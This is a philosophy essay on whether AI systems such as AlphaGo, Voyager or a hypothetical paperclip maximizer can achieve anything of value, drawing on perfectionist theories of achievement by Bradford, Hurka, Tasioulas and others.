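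Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, also doubts that learning or playing Go was difficult for AlphaGo, because it can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. But speed doesn't imply ease, since a mind that ran a million times faster than ours might still struggle through every one of those games.

Bradford's account makes difficulty depend on experience, which has an odd consequence. If two machines run the same program and prove the same theorem by the same steps, but only one of them feels any strain, then only that machine has achieved anything. This is fairly plausible as a claim about whose life went better, but less plausible as a claim about which machine did something difficult.

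To defend Kieval here, we need a kind of effort that doesn't have to feel like anything. Computation is the obvious candidate, since we can measure how much of it a machine does, but a badly written program computes more than a good one. If computation were effort, a programmer could make AlphaGo's victory a greater achievement by adding a useless loop. This is the same problem as in the capsaicin case, except that the loop causes no pain.

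Computation also fits badly with Bradford's threshold, which counts only intense effort. Suppose a proof takes 600 trillion operations, and computing is intense above 1 trillion operations a second. A machine that does 10 trillion a second finishes in a minute, working intensely throughout. A machine that does 10 billion a second takes nearly 17 hours to go through the same steps, and none of its work counts. The threshold therefore implies that the proof is easier for the slower machine, which is hard to believe.

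We could count failures instead. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) treats trial and revision as a feature of thinking in both people and machines. On this view, a mathematician's abandoned proof strategies are part of her work. So are a coding agent's errors, if the agent reads them and edits its program in response. Failed attempts matter if the system keeps them and uses them to shape the result.

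This excludes the useless loop, and it may exclude some real failures too. Most of GPT-6 Astra's extra attempts at the Erdős problems failed. If each attempt started afresh, those failures didn't help later attempts the way an abandoned draft can help a writer with the next one.

The number of failures is a poor measure of difficulty. Someone who opens a four-digit combination lock by trying every number will fail about 5,000 times on average, whereas a locksmith may need only a few tries. Trying every number is tedious, but it isn't a thousand times more difficult than what the locksmith does. We can't infer much about the will from failures either. *Perfection and Success* (von Kriegstein, 2024) describes the will in Bradford's theory as a capacity to implement choices through perseverance. A program that revises its work a million times with no inclination to stop doesn't obviously persevere.

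Theories of pleasure suggest another way to define effort. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) asks whether language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, could feel pleasure. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, they probably can't. But some theories define a pleasant experience by the subject's attitude towards it, such as wanting it to continue, and on those theories suitably designed agents might. We could similarly say that an agent makes an effort when it sticks to a task even though this means giving up something else it wants. A superintelligence would then be making an effort if it used processors to work on a theorem when it badly wanted them for other projects.

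This measure is closer to perseverance than computation is. But it implies that the same proof takes more effort in a busy week than in a quiet one, which seems to confuse how hard a task is with how much else the agent has to give up for it.

Dunkle doesn't need any of these substitutes, because it is enough for him that an average Go player would have to make an enormous effort to beat Lee. If all the competitors are human, we don't need a unit that covers both human effort and machine computation. But if AlphaGo has no life that can go well or badly, his account can show at most that it did something difficult, not that the victory was good for it.

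### Did AlphaGo know what it was doing?

Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo competently caused its wins. He thinks it probably lacks the beliefs and desires that acting for reasons requires, though he sees no reason in principle why a more sophisticated machine couldn't have them.

*AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents may already have beliefs and desires. On a view from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a system has beliefs and desires if its internal states have meanings we can evaluate, cause its behavior, and largely follow the generalizations of everyday psychology. Some language agents store English sentences about what they have observed and what they want, and these sentences directly affect their behavior.

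AlphaGo has no such sentences, but it seems to represent some things. In the second game, its move 37 baffled the commentators. According to a 2017 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, AlphaGo had calculated that a human would make this move about once in 10,000 cases. An estimate like this can be accurate or inaccurate, which is at least part of what makes something a belief.

If these states are beliefs, AlphaGo may well have had enough of them to be competent by Bradford's standard, since it had well-founded estimates of which moves lead to a win. It had no beliefs about tournaments or about whether its opponent was a person, but that may matter no more than Rudy's ignorance of his engine.

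Karlan prefers to explain competence by an agent's capacities and dispositions rather than its beliefs. That makes his doubts harder to sustain, because AlphaGo certainly had a disposition to find winning moves. To keep them, he would have to say that such a disposition amounts to competence only in an agent, and that AlphaGo isn't one.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives a fairly undemanding test for agency, which is whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as acting on beliefs and desires. "It played there because it was trying to win and expected the move to help" seems a much better explanation of AlphaGo's behavior than a list of everything its processors did. List focuses more on setting out the criteria than on deciding whether any current system meets them. But if his test is right, being a computer doesn't by itself disqualify AlphaGo as an agent.

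### Whose victory was it?

Kieval observes that designers often can't work out how their systems succeed, which gives some support to crediting AlphaGo. Its designers presumably couldn't have explained in advance why move 37 was good, so they seem to lack the grasp that Bradford requires. The Prindle Institute quotes David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, as saying that AlphaGo "really discovered this for itself".

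But the designers' failure to understand a move doesn't show that the machine understood it. Charlie didn't know how his golf ball got into the hole, and we don't credit the bird instead. If AlphaGo isn't an agent, move 37 may be a brilliant move that nobody achieved. Surprise isn't enough to make the move AlphaGo's achievement either. *Can AlphaGo be apt subjects for Praise/Blame for "Move 37"?* (2023) draws attention to how surprising the move was, but a move chosen at random would probably have surprised people too. A better reason to credit AlphaGo is that its way of evaluating moves explains why it found a good one.

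The designers also have a claim to the achievement. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, a team of 20 people developed the Go software, and its algorithms contained no genuinely novel insights. Even so, getting familiar techniques to do something they have never done before can be extremely difficult.

These claims are compatible because they concern different results. The team built a program that could beat Lee, and would have achieved just as much if the program had won with other moves. By Hurka's standard of competence, the team also competently defeated Lee, since it chose a good means of doing so. But nobody on the team competently found move 37, so if anyone did, it was AlphaGo.

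### Can training count as practice?

AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself. Perhaps this training is like a violinist's years of practice, and includes the effort that seems to be missing when AlphaGo plays a match.

One objection is that training is something DeepMind did to AlphaGo. A separate algorithm adjusted the program's settings, and the program never decided to practise. I don't think either point is decisive in general, because human practice can be similar. A violinist's brain changes as a result of her playing, without her rewiring it herself, and a child whose parents make her practise the violin is still practising.

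A more troubling possibility is that no agent was there to practise. A network typically starts with random settings and isn't trying to do anything. If an agent appears only partway through training, whatever happened earlier is part of how the agent came to exist, not something it did. Similarly, living sparrows get no credit for the struggles of the countless birds that died before sparrows could fly as they do now.

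This is less of a problem for a system that learns by carrying out its own plans. *AI Wellbeing* discusses Voyager, an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Its designers gave it the goal of discovering and accomplishing as many diverse things as it could. Whenever Voyager crafts a new item, it adds the instructions to a library of skills, and it can then use each skill as a single step towards something more complicated. The designers deserve credit for the goal and the idea of the library, but the library's contents depend on what Voyager tries, so its learning looks much more like practice.

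For Bradford, though, practice is an achievement only if it takes effort, so we still need to know whether a machine can make an effort. Even if it can, the achievement might be the practice rather than the victory, as with Heifetz.

Karlan thinks an achievement doesn't require practice. He imagines SwamPerlman, who comes into existence in a swamp with all the abilities of a virtuoso violinist and three seconds later goes on stage and plays Paganini flawlessly. Karlan counts the performance as a real achievement. But then he can't dismiss AlphaGo's victory just because learning and playing Go were easy for it, since SwamPerlman had an even easier time. He would have to say that AlphaGo, unlike SwamPerlman, isn't an agent.

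### Must the capacities be human?

If a machine does everything Bradford's definition of achievement requires, she could still try to explain why its achievement lacks value, or find a value for it.

List argues that an AI system could have free will, which he defines as intentional agency, alternative courses of action and causal control over what one does. Free will in this sense isn't enough to show that a machine perseveres, because an agent could satisfy all three conditions without ever having to.

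But denying the machine a will removes Kieval's puzzle. On Bradford's account, a machine without a will makes no effort, does nothing difficult and achieves nothing, so there is no valueless achievement to explain. If the machine does make an effort, it has a will. This is an inference from Bradford's account, but it seems to follow directly. The drawback is that a machine could solve our hardest problems for centuries and never achieve anything, just because it felt no strain.

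Kieval's challenge therefore works against Bradford only if exercising the will is worth less when a nonhuman does it, which is hard to believe. Karlan points out that perfectionists value capacities that are essentially or distinctively human, not *uniquely* human. If we discovered aliens with rational wills like ours, it would still be good for us to develop our own. It would be strange to add that the aliens' efforts, though just like ours, had no value.

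Perfectionists would still have to extend their theory to cover the aliens, because its basic principle, as von Kriegstein states it, is only about what is good for human beings. That principle implies nothing about machines, so it doesn't imply that their achievements are worthless.

Each kind of thing could have its own perfection. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Dale Dorsey as saying that perfectionism could in principle apply to any creature, so that the best life for a cat depends on what makes it a cat. The paper suggests that Voyager or a similar system could have significant well-being by perfecting its own capacities.

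But it isn't clear that machines have natures to perfect. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) interprets Aristotle as denying that artefacts have intrinsic natures directed at their functions. A bed supports a sleeper, but nothing in the nature of wood is directed at sleep. We could use the designer's intended function instead, but then a spam filter would flourish by filtering spam, and it is hard to see why that would be good for the filter.

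Bradford's case for including the will rests partly on how common effort is in human life. If superintelligences hardly ever strained, effort wouldn't be characteristic of them. On this approach, even when one did strain, its effort might add nothing to its achievement.

A more promising extension is that exercising reason and the will is good in any agent that has them. This gives the right answer about the aliens. But then we need a reason for choosing these capacities that doesn't depend on their role in human life. According to von Kriegstein, a perfectionist who wants to derive value from a description of our nature can't give the value of exercising these capacities as the reason for choosing them, because that would be circular.

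He adds that Bradford gives no direct argument for perfectionism. She supports it by arguing that it explains and unifies the things that are good for us. This argument is much weaker for machines than for humans, because we have no agreed list of what is good for a machine, so the extended theory has little to explain.

### Achievement without perfectionism

We could also treat achievement as a basic good instead of trying to explain its value in terms of capacities. It would then not matter whether the achiever is human.

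Von Kriegstein gives a reason to take this seriously even if we care only about people. Suppose two inventors make equally good plans and carry them out with equal effort, but one fails because of bad luck. They have exercised reason and the will to the same extent, so a theory that values only the exercise of these capacities can't explain why it is better to succeed. He mentions a newspaper that praised the Wright brothers for their grit and persistence, but "above all" for their success. He has a similar objection to perfectionist accounts of knowledge, since someone with misleading evidence may reason as well as someone whose evidence leads to the truth.

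A perfectionist can reply that success adds no value, and that a competent, effortful failure has just as much of what makes an achievement valuable. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should give this reply, but he also finds it highly counterintuitive. For a machine, it would mean that losing the match to Lee through bad luck could have been worth just as much as winning it.

Treating achievement as a basic good avoids this, but we can then no longer explain why effort makes an achievement better by saying that it exercises a valuable capacity, and that explanation made Bradford's theory attractive. The definition of achievement also becomes much more important. If beating Lee has basic value for AlphaGo, perhaps each of the millions of games it won against itself does too. It seems too easy to produce that much value by leaving a computer on overnight. We could answer that most of those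 wins weren't difficult, but we would still need an account of difficulty that applies to machines.

It may be better to keep part of each view. Perfectionism could explain why exercising reason and the will is good, while competent success is a separate good for any agent that reaches its goal. If S is the value of success, an achievement is worth W + R + U + S. A machine that has goals but makes no effort gets no W or U, but it could still get S, and also R if reason is valuable outside human beings. A system without goals gets no S.

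Von Kriegstein thinks it would be unattractive for perfectionists to add a separate good here, because achievement is supposed to be one of the best examples of a perfectionist good. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one theory to explain everything that is good for us, but it matters less if we mainly want to know whether a machine can achieve anything of value. On the mixed view, a machine without feelings probably can achieve something of value, as long as it is really an agent, but its achievements lack some of the value that ours have.

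### Does it make human achievements worth less?

Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan thinks this is a poor reason for despair. Being the greatest player of all time adds little to the value of playing well. If the universe contained only five Go players, all untalented, one of them might be the greatest ever, but that wouldn't be worth much. Similarly, a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt without making his sprinting any less impressive.

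Dunkle's account is less reassuring if the machines are agents. If enough of them joined the class of Go players and could beat Lee without much effort, beating him would take less effort on average, and a human who beat him would have achieved less.

Karlan also considers whether help from AI will make human achievements too easy. He is optimistic, because people who learn faster can go on to harder things. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, but chess has become more popular, and human players have adopted new openings from the programs.

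Karlan is more worried that people will lose opportunities to achieve things. Biologists once needed great skill and ingenuity to predict how proteins fold. They could still do it by hand, but universities have much less reason to pay them now that AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, can predict the structures. He expects such losses to be worst in unequal societies, where people with money can get the best training and tools, and others may never get the chance to become good at anything difficult.

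## Does the worth of the goal matter?

An agent can be capable of great things and still choose to do something pointless. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge, 2021) describes a harsher version by the philosopher John Tasioulas. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and tries to finish as many lawns as he can in a year. At the end of the year, he has to remember how many blades each lawn had. He finds this fulfilling but not very pleasant, and he has become so good at it that he covers ten times as many lawns as an amateur.

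Joe's work is hard and he does it competently, so it is an achievement by Bradford's definition. It is also about as close as a human life gets to the maximizer's project. If Joe's skill and effort are wasted because nobody has any use for the numbers, the maximizer's are presumably wasted too.

### Is reaching any goal good for you?

Keller (2004) holds that achieving any goal through your own efforts is good for you in one respect, even if the goal is irrational or self-destructive. He agrees that if your goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel, you will be better off not reaching it, because the harm would outweigh the benefit of success. He contrasts this with the Instrumental View, on which reaching a goal benefits you only if the thing you were aiming at would have benefited you anyway. A hedonist, for example, would say that achieving a happy life is good for you because a happy life is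 pleasant.

On Keller's view, Joe's success is good for Joe, and probably very good, because an achievement adds more to welfare the more effort it took. The maximizer's success would also be good for the maximizer, if it can have welfare and made an effort. But this is a claim about the achiever's own life, and doesn't imply that the paperclips make the universe any better.

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, contrasts Keller's view with Thomas Scanlon's more restricted view, on which achieving a goal adds to welfare only if the goal is rational. On this view, if there is no good reason to count grass, Joe gains nothing by succeeding. "Rational" has to mean that there is some reason to want the goal. If it meant only that the agent pursues the goal efficiently, the maximizer's goal would be as rational as any.

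Portmore doesn't take a side, because his argument works with either view. He is more interested in why some successes matter more to us than others. In his example, Abe, Bert and Carl all want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his TV remote once. Bert and Carl each believe they have to press theirs for an hour a day for a year, but Carl's button is stiffer and gives him more aches and pains. Portmore thinks Carl has the most to gain from success because he has sacrificed the most, not because he has made the most effort. He argues that it is good for us when our sacrifices are not in vain.

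If Joe's goal qualifies, his success is very important to him because it redeems the sacrifice of most of his waking life and half his meals. The maximizer may use a galaxy's worth of energy on the project, but it never wanted the energy for anything except paperclips. Unless the work hurts it, it has made no sacrifices for success to redeem.

I doubt, though, that a list of numbers could redeem a year of hunger. If Joe realised at the end of the year that the numbers didn't matter, he would probably conclude that his sacrifices *had* been in vain, even though he reached his goal. I think this is a good reason to prefer the restricted view. Portmore also lists the principle, which he says Scanlon and Joseph Raz discuss, that more comprehensive goals contribute more to welfare. Joe's goal takes up nearly everything he does, so this principle can't be what disqualifies it.

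Hirji accepts that goals matter to how much an achievement improves someone's life, but not that they determine how great the achievement is. Judith, the gifted poet, has a family that leaves her hardly any time to write. If the greatness of her achievement depended on reaching her goal, she could achieve more by aiming lower. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could guarantee itself a perfect record of achievement by aiming only at what it was going to do anyway.

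### Is a worthless achievement a contradiction?

Perhaps Joe hasn't achieved anything, because the word "achievement" implies that the result is good. According to von Kriegstein, this is roughly the view of the philosopher James Griffin, who treats achievement as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like courage or cruelty. On this view, nothing manifestly bad can be an achievement.

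Grass counts and paperclips are worthless but not bad, so we need a stricter condition to exclude them. Griffin may have one. Portmore notes that Griffin uses "accomplishment" for achievements that make a mark on the world and so give a life "weight and point". Joe's numbers make no mark. Filling the universe with paperclips would make about as large a mark as anyone could, so if it isn't an accomplishment, that must be because it has no point.

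Ridge thinks the word "achievement" suggests approval but doesn't imply anything about value. If it did, calling an art heist an achievement but denying that it was good would be a contradiction, and it doesn't sound like one. He concludes that speakers can cancel the suggestion of approval.

Von Kriegstein points out that even if Griffin is right about the word "achievement", we also seem to have the purely descriptive concept that interests Bradford. If we stopped calling Joe's year an achievement, we could still ask whether difficult, competent success is worth anything when its result is worthless, which is the same problem.

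### What does a good result add?

Bradford thinks the value of the product can make an achievement better overall but adds nothing to its essential value. According to Ridge, Bradford also lets the goal matter in another way. She borrows Hurka's principle that a positive attitude towards something good is itself good, and she counts pursuing a goal as a positive attitude towards it. So a researcher who works towards a cure is doing something better in itself than Joe, even if they work equally hard and well.

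This lets Bradford say that Joe is missing something. But she also holds that more difficulty and more exercise of reason make an achievement more valuable, so, as Ridge notes, it isn't clear how she could say that achievements like Joe's have very little value. Counting for twelve hours a day on an empty stomach, day after day, may well take more intense effort than most marathons. Similarly, a maximizer that strained to convert its last galaxy would have an achievement of great essential value, but no extra value from pursuing something good.

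Hurka finds another kind of value in good results. In his half of his paper with Tasioulas, he imagines two equally complex and difficult activities, winning a high-level chess tournament and liberating a nation from oppression. The liberation has better effects, and Hurka thinks this also makes it a better activity in itself. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If his efforts were crucial to Venice surviving after his death, his life's work was better than it would have been if the city had been destroyed.

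Bradford's bonus is for caring about something good, whereas Hurka's is for bringing it about. An engineer who saved Venice only for the fee would get Hurka's bonus but not Bradford's. Someone who loved the city but built flood barriers that failed would get only Bradford's.

Hurka supports his view by observing that we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov or Tiger Woods. But Mandela also risked his life and spent decades in prison, so we may be admiring his courage rather than his results. A cleaner test would be a cryptographer who breaks two equally hard ciphers in the same week, one from a puzzle magazine and one that hides the plans for an attack. Breaking the second seems to be the greater achievement, even after we set aside the value of the lives it saves. But the difference is much less obvious than in Mandela's case, and it may be hard to set the lives aside completely.

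On either view, Joe and the maximizer miss a bonus and keep everything else. Neither view explains the common reaction that Joe has thrown his life away.

Hirji allows the product to affect essential value itself, at least for some capacities. Suppose Judith puts as much effort into her middling sonnets as her brother William puts into his classics. Bradford would then have to say that their achievements have the same essential value. But most of William's effort goes into writing and revising, whereas most of Judith's goes into finding the time to write at all and convincing herself that it isn't a trivial distraction for a woman in her position. Hirji thinks Judith's achievement is largely psychological. She hasn't fully expressed her creative talent, which she could do only by writing something good.

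Bradford replied, in a conversation Hirji reports, that our intuitions don't reliably distinguish essential value from the other kinds. We may be giving William credit for the delight his classics have brought people for generations. The warning is fair, but it doesn't cover all of Hirji's cases. If a talented scientist misses a discovery because a jealous colleague contaminated her samples, she seems to have been prevented from doing her best work, regardless of who would have benefited from it.

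Hirji requires the product to show what its maker can do, not to be good by anyone else's standards. Katy, the less gifted of the two songwriters, fully expresses her creative ability in mediocre songs because they are the best she can write. A pointless project can meet this requirement much more easily. An accurate list of thousands of grass counts shows exactly how good Joe's memory is, so Hirji could call it a remarkable feat of memory and will. If Joe could also have been a first-rate mathematician, as Rawls's man apparently could, her account explains why the year still looks like a waste, because counting never tests his best abilities.

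It's hard to accuse the maximizer of wasting its talents in this way, since converting galaxies into paperclips may take all its engineering ability. The machinery that makes paperclips out of stars shows a great deal of that ability, even though a paperclip itself shows very little. The maximizer probably falls short in practical reason instead, which is also on Hirji's tentative list of capacities. Her example of an achievement of practical reason is performing a good action with the right reasons and desires. If practical reason includes choosing ends well, then ingenuity about means can't fully express it, and the maximizer has barely used it. Hirji doesn't discuss such agents, and a critic could object that choosing ends well is a matter of virtue, not of reason.

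### The argument from games

The best case for the value of achievements with worthless goals comes from sport. Canada gives hockey players its highest honours, and Britain knights footballers. Hurka thinks this admiration rests on the judgment that excellence in games is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives. But a golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole, and a ball's being in a hole has no value. If playing golf well is good in itself, its value must come from the process of getting the ball there.

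Hurka thinks the same is true of many other activities, and that games make it easier to see. When a farmer harvests a field by hand, the food is so important that we may overlook any value in the work. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity, so if money has no value in itself, neither does making it. Hurka disagrees. There is no intrinsic value in people drinking Coke rather than Pepsi, but winning market share can take a complex series of finely balanced decisions, and he thinks that doing it well can have significant worth. He finds a similar idea in Nietzsche, who admired people for organising their aims around a single goal, whatever the goal was, and the maximizer does this more thoroughly than almost any other agent.

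But the argument moves quickly from the process to its difficulty. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that Suits's definition of a game locates the value of playing in the struggle against obstacles, but doesn't specify what that value is. It could be achievement, but also aesthetic experience, education or fitness. Hurka (2021) agrees that games offer valuable aesthetic experiences, but doubts that these account for as much of the value of games as Nguyen claims. If Nguyen is even partly right, some of golf's value is unrelated to its difficulty, and we can't expect every other difficult activity to share it.

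Hurka himself thinks the love of difficulty is a second ground of value, besides difficulty itself. The second depends on the first, because loving difficulty wouldn't be good if difficulty weren't good. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall described sport as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them, and Hurka thinks this fits people who play for love of the game. Hurka's example is Pete Rose, a baseball player so determined to win that people disliked him for it. Near the end of a famous World Series game, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

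Joe seems to have both kinds of value. His counting is hard, and he follows his strange rules entirely for the sake of the activity they make possible. Hurka can still rank Joe's year below a great chess career, because he is willing to discount repetitive work. But he can't justify the lower ranking by saying that grass counts are useless, since moving chess pieces around a board is no more useful.

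### Tasioulas's reply

Tasioulas thinks Joe's case refutes Hurka's view. If overcoming difficulty were good in itself, Joe's year would have considerable value, but Tasioulas sees none in it, apart perhaps from some incidental reasoning. He concludes that overcoming difficulty is valuable only when the activity is worthwhile for some other reason. Ridge calls this other value a "framing value". Tasioulas thinks that in games it is typically play. The abstract of Hurka and Tasioulas's paper describes play, not achievement, as the primary good internal to games.

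Tasioulas has other arguments against Hurka. According to Ridge, one is that Suits's definition makes criminal justice a game. Courts try to prevent crime, follow rules that forbid some efficient ways of preventing it, such as punishing innocent people, and may accept those rules just because they make justified punishment possible. Another is that many games aren't about achievement. A pensioner at her weekly bingo isn't trying to overcome anything, and nor, really, are factory workers who kick a ball around in their lunch break. Tasioulas suspects Hurka of defending games in the spirit of the work ethic.

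The bingo example isn't much of a threat to Hurka's account, because he claims only to explain the value of good games, which have to be reasonably difficult. Joe's case is a bigger problem. Tasioulas asks us to change it so that Joe counts grass for fun, in his free time, for no more than a week a year, and doesn't take it too seriously. Then we add friends who compete with him and an annual festival. It now seems much more plausible that being the best grass-counter is an achievement worth having. The counts are still useless, so on this view the goal doesn't have to be worthwhile, as long as the activity is.

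But these changes also remove the hunger and the wasted year, and add fun and company. Bradford could say that Joe's life contains more good things after the changes, and that his achievement was always one of them. To test this, we could compare the solitary Joe with Moe, who is equally solitary and fasts and counts for just as long, but always loses his place by noon. If Joe's year is better than Moe's in any way, then competently overcoming difficulty seems to have some value without play. I find this plausible, but the difference is small, and much smaller than we would expect if difficulty were a great good.

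Ridge agrees with Tasioulas that difficulty needs a framing value but allows many more kinds, including beauty, humour and usefulness. He tests this on a man who held the record for the longest fingernails. His nails grew to over nine metres, and he was in constant pain and could no longer open his left hand. Ridge sees no value in this achievement. The man clearly had perseverance, which is a virtue, but Ridge thinks that although the virtue is valuable, not every use of it is.

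Ridge also finds a gap in Bradford's argument. She holds that difficult activity exercises the will, and that the *excellent* exercise of a central capacity is good. It doesn't follow that difficult activity is good, because not every exercise of the will has to be excellent. Ridge thinks an exercise of the will is excellent only when it is directed at something worthwhile.

Bradford could answer that we don't judge reason this way. Someone who solves a useless chess problem brilliantly has reasoned excellently, so by the same standard someone who perseveres with a useless task has exercised the will excellently. Ridge could reply that the will is our capacity to commit ourselves to things, so what we commit ourselves to is part of how well we use it. Solving a chess problem doesn't require deciding what is worth doing. If that is right, the maximizer's reasoning could still have great value,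 while its perseverance had none.

One difficulty with the idea of a framing value is how much of it an achievement needs. To use invented numbers, suppose that Joe's skill and effort are worth up to 100, and let F be whatever other value his activity has.

| How F matters | F = 0 | F = 1 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We simply add it | 100 | 101 | 200 |
| Any F at all lets the skill and effort count in full | 0 | 101 | 200 |
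| The skill and effort count in proportion to F | 0 | 2 | 200 |

The middle row is hard to accept. It implies that if one botanist took a mild interest in Joe's numbers, his year would go from worthless to nearly as valuable as Bradford thinks it is. It also implies that a galaxy of paperclips would become a magnificent achievement if one person had a use for a paperclip. The bottom row avoids this and fits the common reaction to Joe. But it implies that a chess champion's achievements are worth a great deal only if chess has a great deal of other value, which anyone who admires chess mainly for its difficulty will want to resist.

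### The player and the maximizer

Golfers and maximizers both use enormous skill to bring about something trivial, but a maximizer would accept the result without the effort, and a golfer would not.

No golfer would press a button that instantly put every golf ball in the world into the nearest hole, because a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole only so that there is something to try to do. A paperclip maximizer would immediately press a button that turned the universe into paperclips, because it wants the paperclips themselves and does the engineering only to get them.

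That makes the maximizer like the farmer without a harvester, except that the farmer's crop feeds his family and nobody needs the paperclips. Hurka's two grounds of value, and the further value he finds in a good result, apply to these cases as follows.

| | Difficult | Chosen for its difficulty | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur golfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Golfer who plays only for money | Yes | No | No, apart from the pay |
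| Farmer without a machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximizer at the limit of its powers | Yes | No | No |

So Hurka's second ground is missing from the maximizer's project, because an agent that valued the difficulty for its own sake would sometimes accept fewer paperclips to keep it, and then it wouldn't be a maximizer. Its devotion to paperclips is no substitute, since Hurka's principle is about loving something *good* for what makes it good. The maximizer might build sub-agents that loved hard problems, if such agents worked better, and their work could then have a value that the maximizer's own work lacks.

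The first ground remains, because Hurka doesn't make the value of difficulty depend on anyone's attitude to it. When he discusses business, he treats an interest in the skill for its own sake as a possible addition to the value of winning market share. Applied strictly, his theory implies that converting galaxies has some value if it is difficult, even though the maximizer would gladly skip it. This is an inference, since Hurka doesn't consider such an agent.

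But the argument from games supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. It starts from our admiration for great players, most of whom, like Rose, love their game, and Hurka explicitly limits his thesis to people who play at least partly for the game's own sake. So we can't infer from our admiration how much of the value would remain without that love.

The golfer who plays only for money might help, because we would probably admire a perfect round almost as much after learning that he was bored by it. However, his round may be beautiful to watch, and Ridge would count that as a framing value. A better human parallel to the maximizer is a collector who wants every beer mat ever printed but hates looking for them. He would buy a complete set if anyone had one. Instead he spends forty years on detective work before he tracks down the last mat. His persistence and ingenuity are impressive,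 and I hesitate to say they were worth nothing. But few people would value his success nearly as much as a great athlete's, or even as much as that of a collector who had enjoyed the hunt.

Tasioulas can explain this easily, since the unhappy collector isn't playing. The maximizer isn't playing either, at least on Ridge's definition of play as unscripted activity done for fun. On Tasioulas's view, the maximizer's project would need some other framing value, and paperclips don't provide one. On Ridge's more generous view, the machinery might be beautiful enough to count.

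Suppose, finally, that two superintelligences fill neighbouring galaxies with paperclips, and neither has an easier way to do it. One is a maximizer. The other has no interest in paperclips, and picked them as an arbitrary goal because it wanted a very hard engineering problem. By Suits's definition, it isn't playing a game, because there is no more efficient method for its rules to forbid. But it is glad there is no shortcut, while the maximizer would take one, so only it has Hurka's second ground of value.

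Many people would find the second project more admirable, or at least less absurd. But someone who explains the difference in Hurka's way can't also call the maximizer's project worthless, because loving those difficulties is good only if there is something good about overcoming them.

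## Do scale and complexity make a pointless project great?

If overcoming difficulties is good whatever the goal, there should be a way to compare difficult projects without asking what they are for. Hurka proposes two formal measures that rank goals by their structure: how far a goal extends over times, places and objects, and how many further goals the agent achieves as means to it. He introduced both in *Perfectionism* and revised them for his Uehiro lectures, which Oxford University Press plans to publish as a book, according to Moore's *Event Summary* (2024).

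The paperclip project looks impressive in both scale and complexity. It covers the universe, and it may need more engineering than everything humans have ever built.

### Extent

Someone who plans a whole career around one aim, or who tries to keep a tradition going for later generations, has a more extended goal than someone who lives from day to day. Hurka thinks goals that include other people may be especially valuable, which might explain why Aristotle took politics as the model of an active life.

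He gives two reasons for valuing extent. First, other animals can intentionally affect only what is near them at the moment, so pursuing a distant or extended goal exercises rational powers that they lack. Second, if achieving something means making the world match your mind, you do more of this when your goal includes more of the world.

Filling the universe with paperclips is about as extended as a goal can be in space, and it takes millions of years, although it includes no people if the galaxies are lifeless. But Hurka argues that the value of knowledge can't grow in proportion to its extent. If it did, knowing a law of physics, which covers every object there is, would be vastly more valuable than knowing a particular fact, and he doesn't find that credible. He concludes that each increase in extent must add less value than the last, and that the total value must have an upper bound.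 He doesn't repeat this argument for achievement, but he measures achievement and knowledge in parallel ways, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

Suppose, with an invented formula, that converting *n* galaxies earns 100*n*/(*n* + 10) points for extent. One galaxy earns about 9 points, ten earn 50, and ninety earn 90. All the galaxies in the universe together earn less than 100, so the maximizer has nine tenths of the possible points after only ninety galaxies. A different formula might approach its limit much later, but with any upper bound, converting more galaxies eventually adds almost nothing to the score.

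The bound fits the first reason for valuing extent better than the second. An agent that can plan for ninety galaxies has already shown that it can think far beyond the here and now, so planning for a billion may require few new abilities. But if what matters is making the world match one's mind, it isn't clear why the billionth galaxy should count for less than the first.

### Why ignore what the goal is?

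In *Perfectionism*, Hurka argued that if rationality is essential to human beings, we should measure how well they exercise it only by the form of their beliefs and goals. In his lectures, he relies more on a comparison with knowledge. Aristotle thought, at least at one point, that the best knowledge is of the best things, the unchanging divine substances. Hurka finds this hard to believe about secular knowledge, because understanding the causes of pleasure is no better in itself than understanding the causes of pain. He thinks the value of knowledge depends on how general it is and how much else it explains, and that we should judge achievements in a similar way, by their extent and by how many other goals they bring together.

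The comparison between achievement and knowledge is imperfect, because achieving a goal makes it real, while knowing about pain doesn't cause any. The worth of a goal might therefore matter to the value of achieving it, even if the worth of a subject doesn't matter to the value of knowing about it.

Hurka can accept that a goal's worth matters, because he counts it separately from the value of achievement. In his example from scientific research, confirming that the Higgs boson exists gave us new knowledge, which is good in itself. If the researchers wanted that knowledge for its own sake, their work also had the value of virtue. Finally, the immensely complex process of confirmation was valuable as an achievement. The paperclip project lacks the first two kinds of value, but that doesn't affect its value as an achievement.

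The parallel with knowledge would also make for a more unified theory. But Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, warns that we shouldn't give up intuitive credibility to unify our values. If formal measures imply something incredible about paperclips, their resemblance to our measures of knowledge doesn't justify accepting them.

Formal measures also ignore how hard the agent finds the task. A maximizer that never works intensely can do very well on them, though it achieves nothing on Bradford's account. Hurka counts Bradford's counterexample, a conversation in one's native language, as a significant achievement. If everyone can hold such a conversation, it doesn't make one person's life better than another's, but it can still be valuable, just as pleasure would still be good if every life contained the same minimum amount of it.

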